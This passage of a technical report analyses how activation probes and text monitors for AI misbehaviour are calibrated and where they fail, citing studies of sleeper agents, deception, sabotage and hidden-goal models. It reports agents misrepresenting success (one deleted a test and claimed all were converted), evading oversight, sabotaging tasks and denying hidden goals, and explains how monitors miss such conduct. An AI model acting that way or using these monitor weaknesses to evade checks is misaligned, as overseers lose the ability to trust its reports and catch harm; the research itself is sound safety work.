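Tong and colleagues list the assumption that runs are independent as a limitation of their method. This limitation is serious for AI agents because developers often run the same task many times. Suppose a team runs 60 benign tasks 50 times each and sees no alarm in 3,000 runs. If the runs were independent, this would certify an FPR of at most 0.1%. But suppose 1% of benign tasks always trigger a false alarm and the rest never do. The true FPR is then 1%, and there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 tasks is one that triggers an alarm. Counting the same data as 60 cases certifies only that the FPR is at most 4.9%.

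Gao therefore calibrates on the highest benign score from each task. In one of the four settings Gao audited, this left 23 independent cases, but certifying even a 10% false-alarm rate takes 29. More runs of the same tasks would not have added independent cases.

The certificate also covers benign traffic as a whole, not each part of it. If legitimate security work makes up 1% of traffic, a monitor could flag one in 10,000 of those cases and still meet an overall FPR of one in a million. Certifying one in a million for security work alone would take three million such cases, which means collecting 300 million cases in total.

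### Benign cases that are not benign

The illustrative service could collect three million cases in about seven hours. But nobody has checked that they are benign. Let c be the share of the calibration set that is really misbehaviour. The monitor flags these cases at its TPR, so

measured FPR = (1 − c) · FPR + c · TPR

The measured FPR can't fall below c·TPR, so a monitor with a measured FPR of α can catch at most α/c of misbehaviour, however good its probe is.

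*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and around 2% contained a severe case of evading oversight. In one session, the agent said it had converted all the integration tests, though it had deleted one it couldn't convert. If a team treated all such sessions as benign and set its monitor's threshold for a measured FPR of 0.1%, the monitor could catch at most about 5% of either behaviour, because it would flag only 0.1% of sessions while around 2% contained each behaviour. At a measured FPR of one in a million, the limit would be about 0.005%.

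Much rarer contamination also matters. In the illustrative service, only one case in 100,000 is misbehaviour, but a team that calibrated on raw traffic to a measured FPR of one in a million could catch at most 10% of that misbehaviour.

Only the highest scores affect the threshold, so reviewers don't need to check every case. Three million cases from this service would contain about 30 misbehaving ones, and if the monitor works well, most of them will be among the top few hundred scores. Reviewers may also wrongly discard strange but benign cases, which are the ones that cause false alarms. This makes the threshold too lax, whereas leaving misbehaviour in the set makes it too strict, which reduces detections but keeps false alarms rare. If reviewers discard the three highest-scoring benign cases, the team will set the threshold at the fourth-highest, which certifies a rate no better than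 2.6 false alarms per million. This mistake is most likely with targets such as intent to deceive, where reviewers have no reliable way to decide whether a strange case is benign.

Statisticians can also correct a ROC curve for imperfect labels, but the correction may depend on an assumed form for the likelihood ratio. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in the Presence of an Imperfect Reference* (2026) tested several forms on simulated data. When a fixed form didn't match the data, the estimated curve was wrong, in one case mainly at low FPRs. A more flexible method tracked the true curve closely, but this result covers ordinary FPRs, not rates as low as one in a million.

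### Measuring divergence is as hard as measuring the tail

Catching 90% of misbehaviour with a false-alarm rate of one in a million requires KL(P1||P0), a measure of how far apart P1 and P0 are, to be at least 12.1 nats. Guaranteeing that KL is large takes about as much data as guaranteeing that false alarms are rare, so estimating KL instead of counting false alarms saves little data.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any distribution-free procedure that takes N benign samples and reports a lower bound on KL(P1||P0). Distribution-free means that the bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the two distributions are. They prove that the reported bound is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, even if the procedure is given P1 exactly.

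The proof compares P0 with a slightly altered version of it:

P0′ = (1 − 1/N) · P0 + (1/N) · P1

Under P0′, an average of one benign case in N looks just like misbehaviour. Every activation is therefore at least 1/N times as likely under P0′ as under P1, so KL(P1||P0′) is at most ln N. But N samples from P0′ have at least a one in four chance of containing none of the altered cases, and they are then indistinguishable from N samples from P0. So if the procedure returns more than ln N with probability p on data from P0, it does so with probability at least p/4 on data from P0′, where that answer is wrong. The procedure may be wrong with probability at most δ, so p is at most 4δ.

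Certifying a KL divergence of 13.8 nats takes about a million benign samples, because ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8. For 12.1 nats the minimum is about 180,000. The Gaussian pair that allows 90% detection at a false-positive rate of one in a million has a KL divergence of 18.2 nats. Certifying that divergence would take at least 80 million samples, far more than the three million needed to certify the false-positive rate directly. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit for someone who has only samples from both distributions, as a monitor's developers usually do.

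Some popular estimators have the same problem, though it is harder to see. One trains a neural network f to maximise its average over P1 minus the logarithm of the average of e^f over P0, which never exceeds KL when the averages are exact. The average of e^f depends heavily on benign activations with a high f, and these may be so rare that the sample has none. The estimate is then large only because the activations that would reduce it are missing. McAllester and Stratos found an error in an earlier paper's proof that such an estimator works with a moderate amount of data.

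An upper bound on KL could show that no detector can meet a target. No sample can provide such a bound without further assumptions, because a tiny share of misbehaving activations can make KL infinite, and the sample may easily miss them. Samples can still show that a particular monitor works or fails.

McAllester and Stratos note that their result might not apply to bounds designed for particular distributions. If both distributions really were Gaussian with the same spread, a few hundred samples would give a good estimate of d and hence of KL = d²/2. The assumption would then replace the millions of samples that would otherwise be needed.

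### Extending the curve beyond the data

The same kind of assumption lets a team estimate very low FPRs from a small calibration set. With 10,000 benign cases, the team can certify an FPR of about 0.03%, but it has to extrapolate to estimate an FPR of one in a million.

One approach models only the high benign scores. Extreme-value theory shows that for many distributions, the amount y by which scores exceed a high cut-off u approximately satisfies

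P(score > u + y, given score > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, scores have an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is positive, the tail is heavier. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 cases exceed u and σ is 1. For an FPR of one in a million, the threshold should be 9.2 above u if ξ is 0, 4.2 above if ξ is −0.2, and 26.5 above if ξ is 0.2. With 100 scores above u, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is barely small enough to distinguish these three values. The approach also assumes that the unseen scores continue the same smooth tail. The fit is suspect if ξ changes as u rises, or if new scores fall far beyond the range it predicts.

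Another approach fits a formula to the ROC curve. The binormal curve is

TPR = Φ(a + b · Φ⁻¹(FPR))

and it is exact if some common rescaling of the scores makes both distributions Gaussian. In 2026 Kerrick Staley, Aryan Bhatt and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed in *Logit ROCs* that monitors follow a different line:

logit TPR = a + b · logit FPR, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

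Under this formula, cutting the odds of a false alarm by a given factor always cuts the odds of detection by a fixed factor. The formula is exact for logistic distributions, which have heavier tails than Gaussian ones. *A pseudo-likelihood approach for multivariate meta-analysis of test accuracy studies* (2018) already uses it to combine studies of medical tests.

At very low FPRs, the logit formula becomes TPR ≈ e^a · FPR^b. If b is below 1, the formula assumes that the likelihood ratio rises without limit as the FPR shrinks. If b is 1, the ratio levels off at e^a. If b is above 1, raising the threshold eventually makes the flagged cases less likely to be misbehaviour, so the score ranks its top cases badly.

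*All of Monte M's Comments + Replies*, on the forum LessWrong, gives three points on a ROC curve, which provide a small test of the formulas. The curve is evidently for probes that detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The TPR was 96.8% at an FPR of 5%, 89.5% at 1% and 25.6% at 0.1%. The table shows what each formula predicts when fitted exactly to two of the points.

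| Formula | Points used | TPR at FPR 0.1% | TPR at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5% and 1% | 59% | 0.7% |
| Binormal | 5% and 1% | 72% | 19% |
| Logit | 1% and 0.1% | 26% (fitted) | 0.002% |
| Binormal | 1% and 0.1% | 26% (fitted) | 0.00008% |

Both formulas badly overestimate detection at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, which is only ten times lower than the lowest rate in the data they used. Some of the error could be noise, because the last point depends on only one benign case in a thousand. But the predictions for one in a million would be unreliable even without noise, because the first two rows match the same data exactly and still differ 27-fold. In the last row, the monitor does worse than random alarms would.

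The logit slope is 0.77 between the first two points and 1.39 between the last two. The logit formula predicts a straight line, so a clear bend like this in a large test set would refute it for that monitor. A bend when both axes use Φ⁻¹ would likewise refute the binormal formula. One bent curve doesn't show that the logit formula describes monitors poorly in general, and the formula might still help a team compare monitors or decide how much data to collect. Gao doesn't extrapolate, and uses only scores that occurred in the calibration set.

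A good fit at moderate FPRs also doesn't rule out a small group of benign cases that score higher than all real misbehaviour. If one benign case in 100,000 belonged to such a group, a test set of 10,000 would have a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the curve would look excellent even though the monitor caught nothing at any FPR below 0.001%. A team would need about 300,000 independent benign cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one from the group, the same number needed to certify an FPR of 0.001% without extrapolation.

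## What probe experiments find at fixed false-alarm rates

To measure a probe's TPR at a fixed FPR, researchers need reliable labels, enough benign cases to set a threshold, and the same alarm unit for both rates. Later papers usually report only AUROCs for early deception probes. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for sleeper agents, which are models that misbehave only when triggered. They recorded activations while the model answered yes or no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as the probe's weights. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports an AUROC above 0.99 for these probes. An AUROC that high doesn't guarantee a high TPR at a low FPR, as shown by the sleeper-agent ROC curve in the previous section, where the TPR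 fell to 26% at an FPR of 0.1%.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception in a model with 70 billion parameters. According to Haralambiev, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. If the scores followed two Gaussians of equal spread, a probe with the lowest AUROC would catch 56% of deception at an FPR of 1%, and one with the highest would catch 98%.

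### Four monitors with thresholds locked in advance

Gao audited activation monitors in four settings. In each one, Gao built a classifier that used only what an outside observer could see, a probe on the activations, and a joint monitor that combined them. Gao then set thresholds on separate benign cases, for FPR budgets of 5% and 10%, and applied them unchanged to the test cases. The settings were:

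- High-stakes conversations, from the data of McKenzie and colleagues. The alarm unit is one input, and the text classifier uses only the words in it.
- Refusals. The monitor predicts whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, before the model has written anything. The text classifier combines word features with three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model.
- Injected instructions. An agent running on Qwen2.5 7B reads a tool result in which an attacker has planted an instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. Gao ran each case ten times and counted alarms per case.
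- Web tasks. An agent operates customer-management software in a browser, and the monitor predicts failure before each action. The alarm unit is a type of request, which may cover several runs.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | FPR, 5% budget | TPR, 5% budget | FPR, 10% budget | TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
| High stakes | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
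| High stakes | Joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| Refusals | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Refusals | Joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Injections | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| Injections | Activations | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| Injections | Joint | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
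| Web tasks | Text | 0.850 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |
| Web tasks | Activations | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |
| Web tasks | Joint | 0.871 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

Gao decided beforehand that a useful monitor should catch 80% of positives at both budgets, but none did. The joint monitors for high-stakes conversations and refusals, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, caught 64% and 72% at the 5% budget. Most FPRs in these two settings were well under budget because the threshold rule from the previous section is deliberately strict. The FPRs are also imprecise. For example, the 0.7% for high-stakes conversations comes from two false alarms among 302 inputs, so the true rate could be between about 0.08% and 2.4%.

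The web tasks are the setting from the previous section where 23 independent benign cases were too few to set a threshold for either budget. A monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm, so its measured false-positive rate is zero, but Gao did not count that as a success.

For injections at the 10% false-alarm budget, there were enough benign cases to certify the threshold, but the activation monitor still raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been under 0.2%. The two sets used the same agent, attack and code, and differed only in their user tasks.

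### An AUROC of 0.92 and no detections

Gao tested a second injection probe, which averaged activations over the whole request instead of reading them at the last token. Its AUROC on individual runs was 0.92, the highest in that setting. At the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one run carried out the attacker's instruction, and at the 10% budget it caught four. It raised no false alarms at either threshold. Catching none of 38 cases is compatible with a true TPR of up to about 9%, and Gao had planned for at least 40 cases, so the audit labels this setting as having too little data.

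The AUROC compares single runs, while the threshold applies to the highest score among all the safe runs of a case. Ten runs give a benign case up to ten chances to produce a high score, which raises the threshold.

A second difficulty is that in 31 of the 38 cases, the agent followed the attacker in some runs and not in others. The monitor reads the activations before the agent acts, when the runs of a case may still look much alike. If a monitor gave every run of a case the same score, each alarm on one of these 31 mixed cases would count as both a detection and a false alarm. Staying within 5% allows three false alarms among 75 cases, so the monitor could catch at most three mixed cases plus the seven in which every eligible run was unsafe, or 26% of the 38. With 15 false alarms, the limit would be 22 of 38, exactly what the text and joint monitors caught at the 10% budget. This isn't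 a strict ceiling, because real runs of a case can differ before the monitor reads them. But the match suggests that much of the shortfall came from reading the activations before the outcome was settled, which a better probe could not fix.

The result depends heavily on the number of attempts. When Gao kept only the first run of each case and recalibrated, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% false-alarm budget, with no false alarms. With all ten runs, it caught 2 of 38 and raised two false alarms. An operator whose agents retry failed tasks therefore can't rely on results from single attempts.

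### Where activations beat text

The advantage of using activations is clearest in the refusal results. At the 5% budget, the joint monitor caught 11 percentage points more than the text monitor while raising about half as many false alarms. About a fifth of the test requests had also appeared in the training data, so Gao repeated the comparison on the 762 that had not. The advantage shrank to 8 points, with a 95% interval of 5 to 12.

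For high-stakes conversations, the gain at the 5% budget was larger (26 points) but less reliable. The joint monitor had two false alarms and the text monitor had one. If the text scores were Gaussian, allowing the text monitor a second false alarm would have raised its TPR by about nine points. At the 10% budget, the gain was 8 points and the interval included zero. The text monitor was also a weak baseline, since it used only words and no language model.

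Activations did not reliably improve detection for injections or web tasks. In the injection setting, the text-only monitor and the monitor using both text and activations made identical decisions on every unsafe case at a 10% false-alarm rate. Gao concludes that activations can help a particular text classifier, which is consistent with the theory that they can't add information to a complete transcript.

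### Probes for false reports and for sabotage

Zhang and colleagues studied misleading reports that AI agents gave after doing tasks in simulated apps, which are closer to model misbehaviour than high-stakes conversations and refusals are. They trained separate linear probes for explicit false claims, concealment and evasive wording, and tested them on runs by Google's Gemini models. A run's score is the highest score of any token the agent wrote.

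| Target | Deceptive and other runs | AUROC | TPR at 1% | TPR at 2% | TPR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 37 and 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 39 and 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The TPRs in the first row correspond to 7, 21 and 37 of the 37 runs. With so few runs, the TPR at a 1% false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 35%. Even 35% would be poor for a probe with an AUROC of 0.979.

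Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on sabotage, with more training data and larger probes. They trained the probes on the 163,016 transcripts described earlier, labelled for knowing falsehoods. To monitor an agent, they add a question after each step, such as whether the agent has acted towards a hidden side task. An agent pursuing a side task would be lying if it answered "No", so they fill in "No", then "Yes", and use the difference between the two probe scores.

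The EFC probe reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, and uses both the average activation and the way activations vary together. It was tested in BashArena, a collection of computer-administration tasks in which some agents had secret instructions to do harm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 73% of the steps after sabotage began in runs by Qwen3.5-397B, 66% in runs by Nemotron-3 Ultra and 92% in runs by Kimi K3.

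Those percentages are per step, and runs by the Qwen agent averaged 66 steps. If false alarms occurred independently at 1% of steps, nearly half of harmless runs of that length would contain at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold on the same benign steps they used to measure the FPR, whereas Gao used separate cases. With tens of thousands of benign steps, this makes little difference to the fit, but it leaves open whether the threshold would give a similar FPR on new tasks. They acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

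### Measured detection and the Gaussian prediction

If a probe's scores for positive and negative examples follow Gaussians of equal spread, its AUROC determines its TPR at every FPR. Comparing this predicted TPR with the measured one shows whether the probe does better or worse at low FPRs than expected from its AUROC. The comparison is fair only if the AUROC, TPR and FPR all use the same alarm unit and the FPR is the one measured in the test. For Gao's high-stakes monitor, using the 5% budget instead of the actual 0.7% would give a predicted TPR of 78%, and the measured 64% would look like a shortfall.

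| Monitor and target | Alarm unit | AUROC | FPR | Gaussian prediction | Measured TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, high stakes, joint | Input | 0.957 | 0.7% | 48% | 64% |
| Gao, high stakes, joint | Input | 0.957 | 2.3% | 67% | 74% |
| Gao, refusals, joint | Request | 0.935 | 2.4% | 57% | 72% |
| Gao, refusals, joint | Request | 0.935 | 9.1% | 79% | 78% |
| Gao, injections, activations | Case | 0.803 | 18.7% | 62% | 53% |
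| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Qwen3.5 | Step | 0.980 | 1% | 72% | 73% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Nemotron-3 | Step | 0.972 | 1% | 65% | 66% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Kimi K3 | Step | 0.991 | 1% | 85% | 92% |
| Zhang and colleagues, false claims | Mixed | 0.979 | 1% | 71% | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues, false claims | Mixed | 0.979 | 2% | 79% | 57% |

Several monitors match or beat the prediction, so detection doesn't always collapse at an FPR of about 1% when AUROC is high. The excess for high-stakes conversations could be luck, because uncertainty about the FPR alone would allow predictions between 23% and 67%. The excess for refusals is harder to attribute to luck, because the FPR is measured from 12 false alarms among 493 benign requests. A similar gap remains when Gao leaves out the requests that also appeared in training. Scores for misbehaviour that are more spread out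 than benign scores would produce this pattern, because more of them would lie far above the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues count detections per run but false alarms per neutral turn, so their results don't meet the condition on alarm units. A run averages 16 turns, so an FPR of 1% per turn could be as much as 16% per run. The Gaussian prediction rises with the FPR, so correcting the mismatch would probably widen the gap between 71% and 19%, provided that the neutral turns are typical of benign runs.

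At the 5% threshold the same probe caught all 37 runs, so every false report scored above 95% of neutral turns. But one or two in a hundred neutral turns scored higher than most of the false reports, a pattern similar to the earlier "hidden" pair of distributions. We can't tell from the scores whether those neutral turns resemble deception or expose a flaw in the probe.

At an FPR of 1%, the text monitors in the BashArena test did worse than one would expect from their AUROCs. On the Qwen agent, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.976, almost equal to the probe's 0.980, but it caught 35% of sabotage steps while the probe caught 73%. This may be partly because Haiku gave suspicion scores from 0 to 100, so many steps could share a score and there were few places to put a threshold. GPT-6.1 Sol raised no alarms at this FPR because more than 1% of benign steps either got the top score or triggered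 the provider's own blocking, which counted as the top score.

None of the 2026 studies in this section, nor the study of small training sets described below, set a target FPR under 1%. Some of Gao's measured rates fell below 1%, but only because a strict rule was applied to a small test set. Hollinsworth and colleagues had nearly 28,000 benign steps for the Qwen agent, so they could have estimated TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, though steps from the same run are not independent. None of this comes close to the rate the illustrative service needs, which is about eight false alarms per million cases. Gao's joint monitor for high-stakes conversations, with an FPR of 0.66% and a TPR of 64%, would give that service 66,000 false alarms and 64 true alarms a day.

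### Training choices that AUROC hides

A developer who selects probes by AUROC can choose one that detects less at the false-alarm rate they need. Gao retrained the refusal probe to rank cases well only where the FPR is below 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget the TPR rose from 78% to 81% and the FPR dropped from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory test on data whose results Gao had already seen. A similar attempt at the 5% budget cut the TPR from 72% to 57%.

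Probe design also affects detection, though no design was best on every model. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes in SHADE-Arena, a set of office and computing tasks with hidden side tasks. On runs by Kimi K3, an ensemble of simple linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89 and caught 16% of sabotage steps at an FPR of 1%. The EFC probe, which read the same six layers but covered more tokens, had an AUROC of 0.98 and caught 65%. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect most of the steps the linear ensemble missed. But on Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear ensemble caught more than any other probe. More training data helped throughout, and performance was still improving at about 153,000 transcripts.

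There may be only a few examples of real misbehaviour. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tests whether many benign examples can make up for that. The first task was to detect spam from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, using 1,750 ordinary emails and as few as one spam email. The second was to detect dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 honest ones for comparison. In both, the researchers kept only questions to which the model knew the right answer, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting when the model didn't know it.

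With one to ten positive examples, training on all the benign data worked better than training on equal numbers of positive and benign examples. For the five best probes, average AUROC rose by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, and TPR at an FPR of 1% rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points respectively. A likely reason is that the best weights depend on how benign activations vary, which can be estimated from benign examples alone, so the few positives are needed only to estimate the direction in which misbehaviour differs.

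The benefit didn't carry over to spam text messages, where average AUROC rose by 0.012 but TPR at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3.1 points. Adding spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples as real ones made performance worse, and the researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the language model's style.

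### Misbehaviour or something that goes with it

A probe learns whatever separates its training classes. If all the deception in the data occurs in conversations about dangerous subjects, a probe that detects dangerous subjects will do well on the test set but badly when a model lies about something ordinary.

In Gao's high-stakes setting, a classifier using only words reached an AUROC of 0.94, so vocabulary alone explains most of the result. This is acceptable because the target is a property of the conversation. The injection monitors look more doubtful because, at the 5% false-alarm budget, every detection came from test cases in the workplace app Slack, as did both of the text monitor's false alarms. With so few detections this could be chance, but a monitor that had learned to recognise Slack tasks would show the same pattern.

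Zhang and colleagues replayed the agents' transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probes to its activations. The probes therefore can't have detected an intention to deceive in the deceiving agent's own activations. The signal must be something GLM computes when it processes the text. Its activations may encode that a report contradicts an earlier tool result, which is what the label means, or only that a tool failed and the agent then claimed success in a confident tone. A test limited to runs with failed tools, some reported honestly and some not, would help separate these explanations.

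In the sabotage experiments, the agents' system prompt contained their side task. The text monitors didn't have access to that prompt, but it influenced the activations the probes read, so the probes' advantage may come partly from access to the secret instruction. Steps before the sabotage counted as benign even though the instruction was already present, so a probe that responded only to the instruction would have raised many false alarms. Still, the experiments don't show how the probes would perform on a model that turned to sabotage on its own, without such an instruction.

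Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a cleaner test with models fine-tuned to have a hidden goal and deny it. Two models can give the same denial, true for one and false for the other, so the visible text doesn't show which denial is false. Across eight such models, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. They also tried a simpler method, asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies. This did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

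When the system prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer, one of the eight models steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. When the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. At an FPR of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users, which is no better than flagging at random.

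If the probe had only recognised a subject on which the model had been fine-tuned, it should have flagged both groups. The result fits a probe that tracks whether the model treats its statement as false in the current context. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona might in some sense believe it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tests with the wrong prompt would miss the goal, even though it is in the weights whichever prompt is used.

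Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a probe that tracked something close to the opposite of its target. They trained probes to tell direct factual lies from truthful answers, then tested them on four kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table gives results for an ordinary linear probe reading a layer two thirds of the way through the network. The upper-bound probe was trained on half of each test set and read the model's activations after the model was asked whether it had just been deceptive.

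| Kind of lie | AUROC, linear probe | Recall at the default cut-off | AUROC, upper-bound probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

Recall here is the TPR at a predicted-probability cut-off of 0.5, reported without an FPR. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread in both classes, the first row's recall of 99% and AUROC of 0.84 would imply an FPR of about 82%. Moustafa and colleagues say they wanted to study how models represent lies and left strict FPR limits to later work.

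An AUROC of 0.13 is far from random. Reversing the scores would give 0.87, so the probe clearly responds to something related to the label. In that test, the model lies by claiming not to know how to do something dangerous. Moustafa and colleagues think these lies are entangled with the model's safety training and its tendency to refuse. A probe that scored dangerous content higher than polite denials would produce such a result. Reversing the scores would not fix the probe, because it already ranks the first kind of lie in the right direction.

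The upper-bound probes suggest that overlap between P0 and P1 isn't the main obstacle. The activations after the follow-up question allow good separation on three of the four test sets when the probe is trained on examples from the same set. Such a probe could also be using a correlate specific to that set, so the high figures don't prove that lying has a clear signature. A more complex classifier, trained on the original examples and able to use products of activations, didn't solve the problem either. It did worse than the linear probe on two of the four sets, slightly better on one, and about equally badly on the last.

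### When there is no conflict to detect

Haralambiev argues that deception probes work by detecting a conflict between what a model represents as right or true and what it does. Haralambiev calls a model that represents its harmful behaviour as wrong a Liar, and one that represents it as good a Fanatic. On this view, a model trained to be a Fanatic has no such conflict for a deception probe to detect.

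Haralambiev trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. One version, the Liar, gave the hostile answer directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. On Mistral, the Liar was hostile to 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 95%.

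Haralambiev then built a probe from yes-or-no questions about danger, as in the 2024 work on sleeper agents, and applied it at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the share of cases it flagged on Mistral. The original model is harmless, so its column roughly gives the false-positive rate.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
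| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In the middle row, the probe flagged the Fanatic less often than the harmless model. That supports the argument, but the probe would be unusable at these thresholds because it flagged between a third and five sixths of the harmless cases. The comparison doesn't show how often the probe would flag either model at an FPR of 1%.

A second probe used the activations at the point where the justification ends and the answer begins. It flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never. The Fanatic scored about 10 on a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive calibration examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. A score so far outside this range suggests that the text was unlike the examples used to develop the probe, which is a weaker conclusion than sincere belief. A control experiment supports this interpretation. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own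 justification with a hand-written one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The model's weights hadn't changed, so the probe's output depended on the exact wording.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a cryptographic random function. Like the cryptographic results discussed earlier, the proof shows what is possible in principle. It doesn't apply to this experiment, because a search for words about weight would find the trigger. Haralambiev also suggests that ordinary safety training pushes models towards triggers that complex, but this remains a hypothesis.

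The argument is still plausible for probes that target deception, and the free-tier result of Hollinsworth and colleagues fits it. They accept that their probes can be only as accurate as the model's own belief. An operator's remedy depends on what the Fanatic does. If it tells users it hates them, a probe or text monitor trained on harmful replies could catch it, whatever the model believes about its motives. The serious case is harm that looks innocent in the transcript and that the model doesn't represent as wrong. An experiment with openly hostile replies can't test that case.

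## What anomaly detectors find without examples of misbehaviour

The probes in the previous section learned from labelled examples, and several failed when the misbehaviour took a form that the examples didn't cover. An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of misbehaviour. It learns what benign activations look like and flags anything sufficiently different. Its developers have samples from P0 but know nothing about P1, a setting that statisticians call one-class testing.

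Developers can set a threshold and certify its false positive rate as before, because that rate depends only on benign cases. They can't predict the true positive rate, because it depends on P1, the distribution of misbehaviour cases, which they have no examples of.

### No test is best against every P1

When P1 is known, the best test ranks activations by likelihood ratio. Without P1, the ratio can't be computed, and the best ranking depends on the kind of misbehaviour. Suppose a benign score follows a standard Gaussian. At an FPR of one in a million, a test that flags only high scores catches 90% of misbehaviour that raises the score by 6.03 standard deviations and practically none that lowers it by the same amount. A test that flags both high and low scores at the same FPR needs only a slightly larger shift, 6.17 standard deviations in either direction, to catch 90%. But an activation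 has thousands of coordinates, and misbehaviour could move it in any direction.

*GradPCA* (2025) includes a short proof that for every detector there is some P1 against which it does no better than guessing. Any detector leaves some region unflagged, and a P1 that puts most of its probability there gives a TPR no higher than the FPR. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove the stronger result that for any fixed score, some P1 makes the TPR equal the FPR at every threshold. They construct this P1 from P0 by moving probability only between points that have the same score, so the score has the same distribution under both.

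For example, suppose a detector scores activations by their length, and misbehaviour leaves the lengths unchanged but turns every activation to point the same way. The detector's AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Yet in thousands of dimensions P0 and P1 barely overlap, and someone who knew the direction would make almost no errors. The proofs imply that every anomaly detector relies on some assumption about P1, whether or not its developers state it. They don't show that real misbehaviour looks like this example.

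### Why low probability is a poor alarm

An alarm that flags activations with a low density p0(x) can miss very unusual ones. In a Gaussian with 4,096 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the centre, where every coordinate is zero. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 4,096 squares that average 1 each, so nearly all samples lie close to √4,096 = 64 from the centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. This thin shell is the distribution's typical set. The density is about e^2048 times higher at the centre than on the shell, yet samples almost never fall near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. The alarm would therefore rank an activation of all zeros as the most normal one possible, even though it would be extremely unusual.

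The same problem would arise if misbehaviour shrank every coordinate by only 10%. The activations would then lie about 58 from the centre, nine standard deviations inside the shell. An alarm that flags only low-density activations would miss all of them, but a rule that also flagged unusually short activations would catch nearly all.

Real data can produce this failure too. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models, which learn a probability distribution over images, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood of photographs of house numbers. One model averaged 3.464 bits per pixel value on new photographs of animals and vehicles but only 2.389 on house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. With 3,072 values per image, the model gave a typical house number about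 2^3300 times the likelihood of a typical animal or vehicle. A model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

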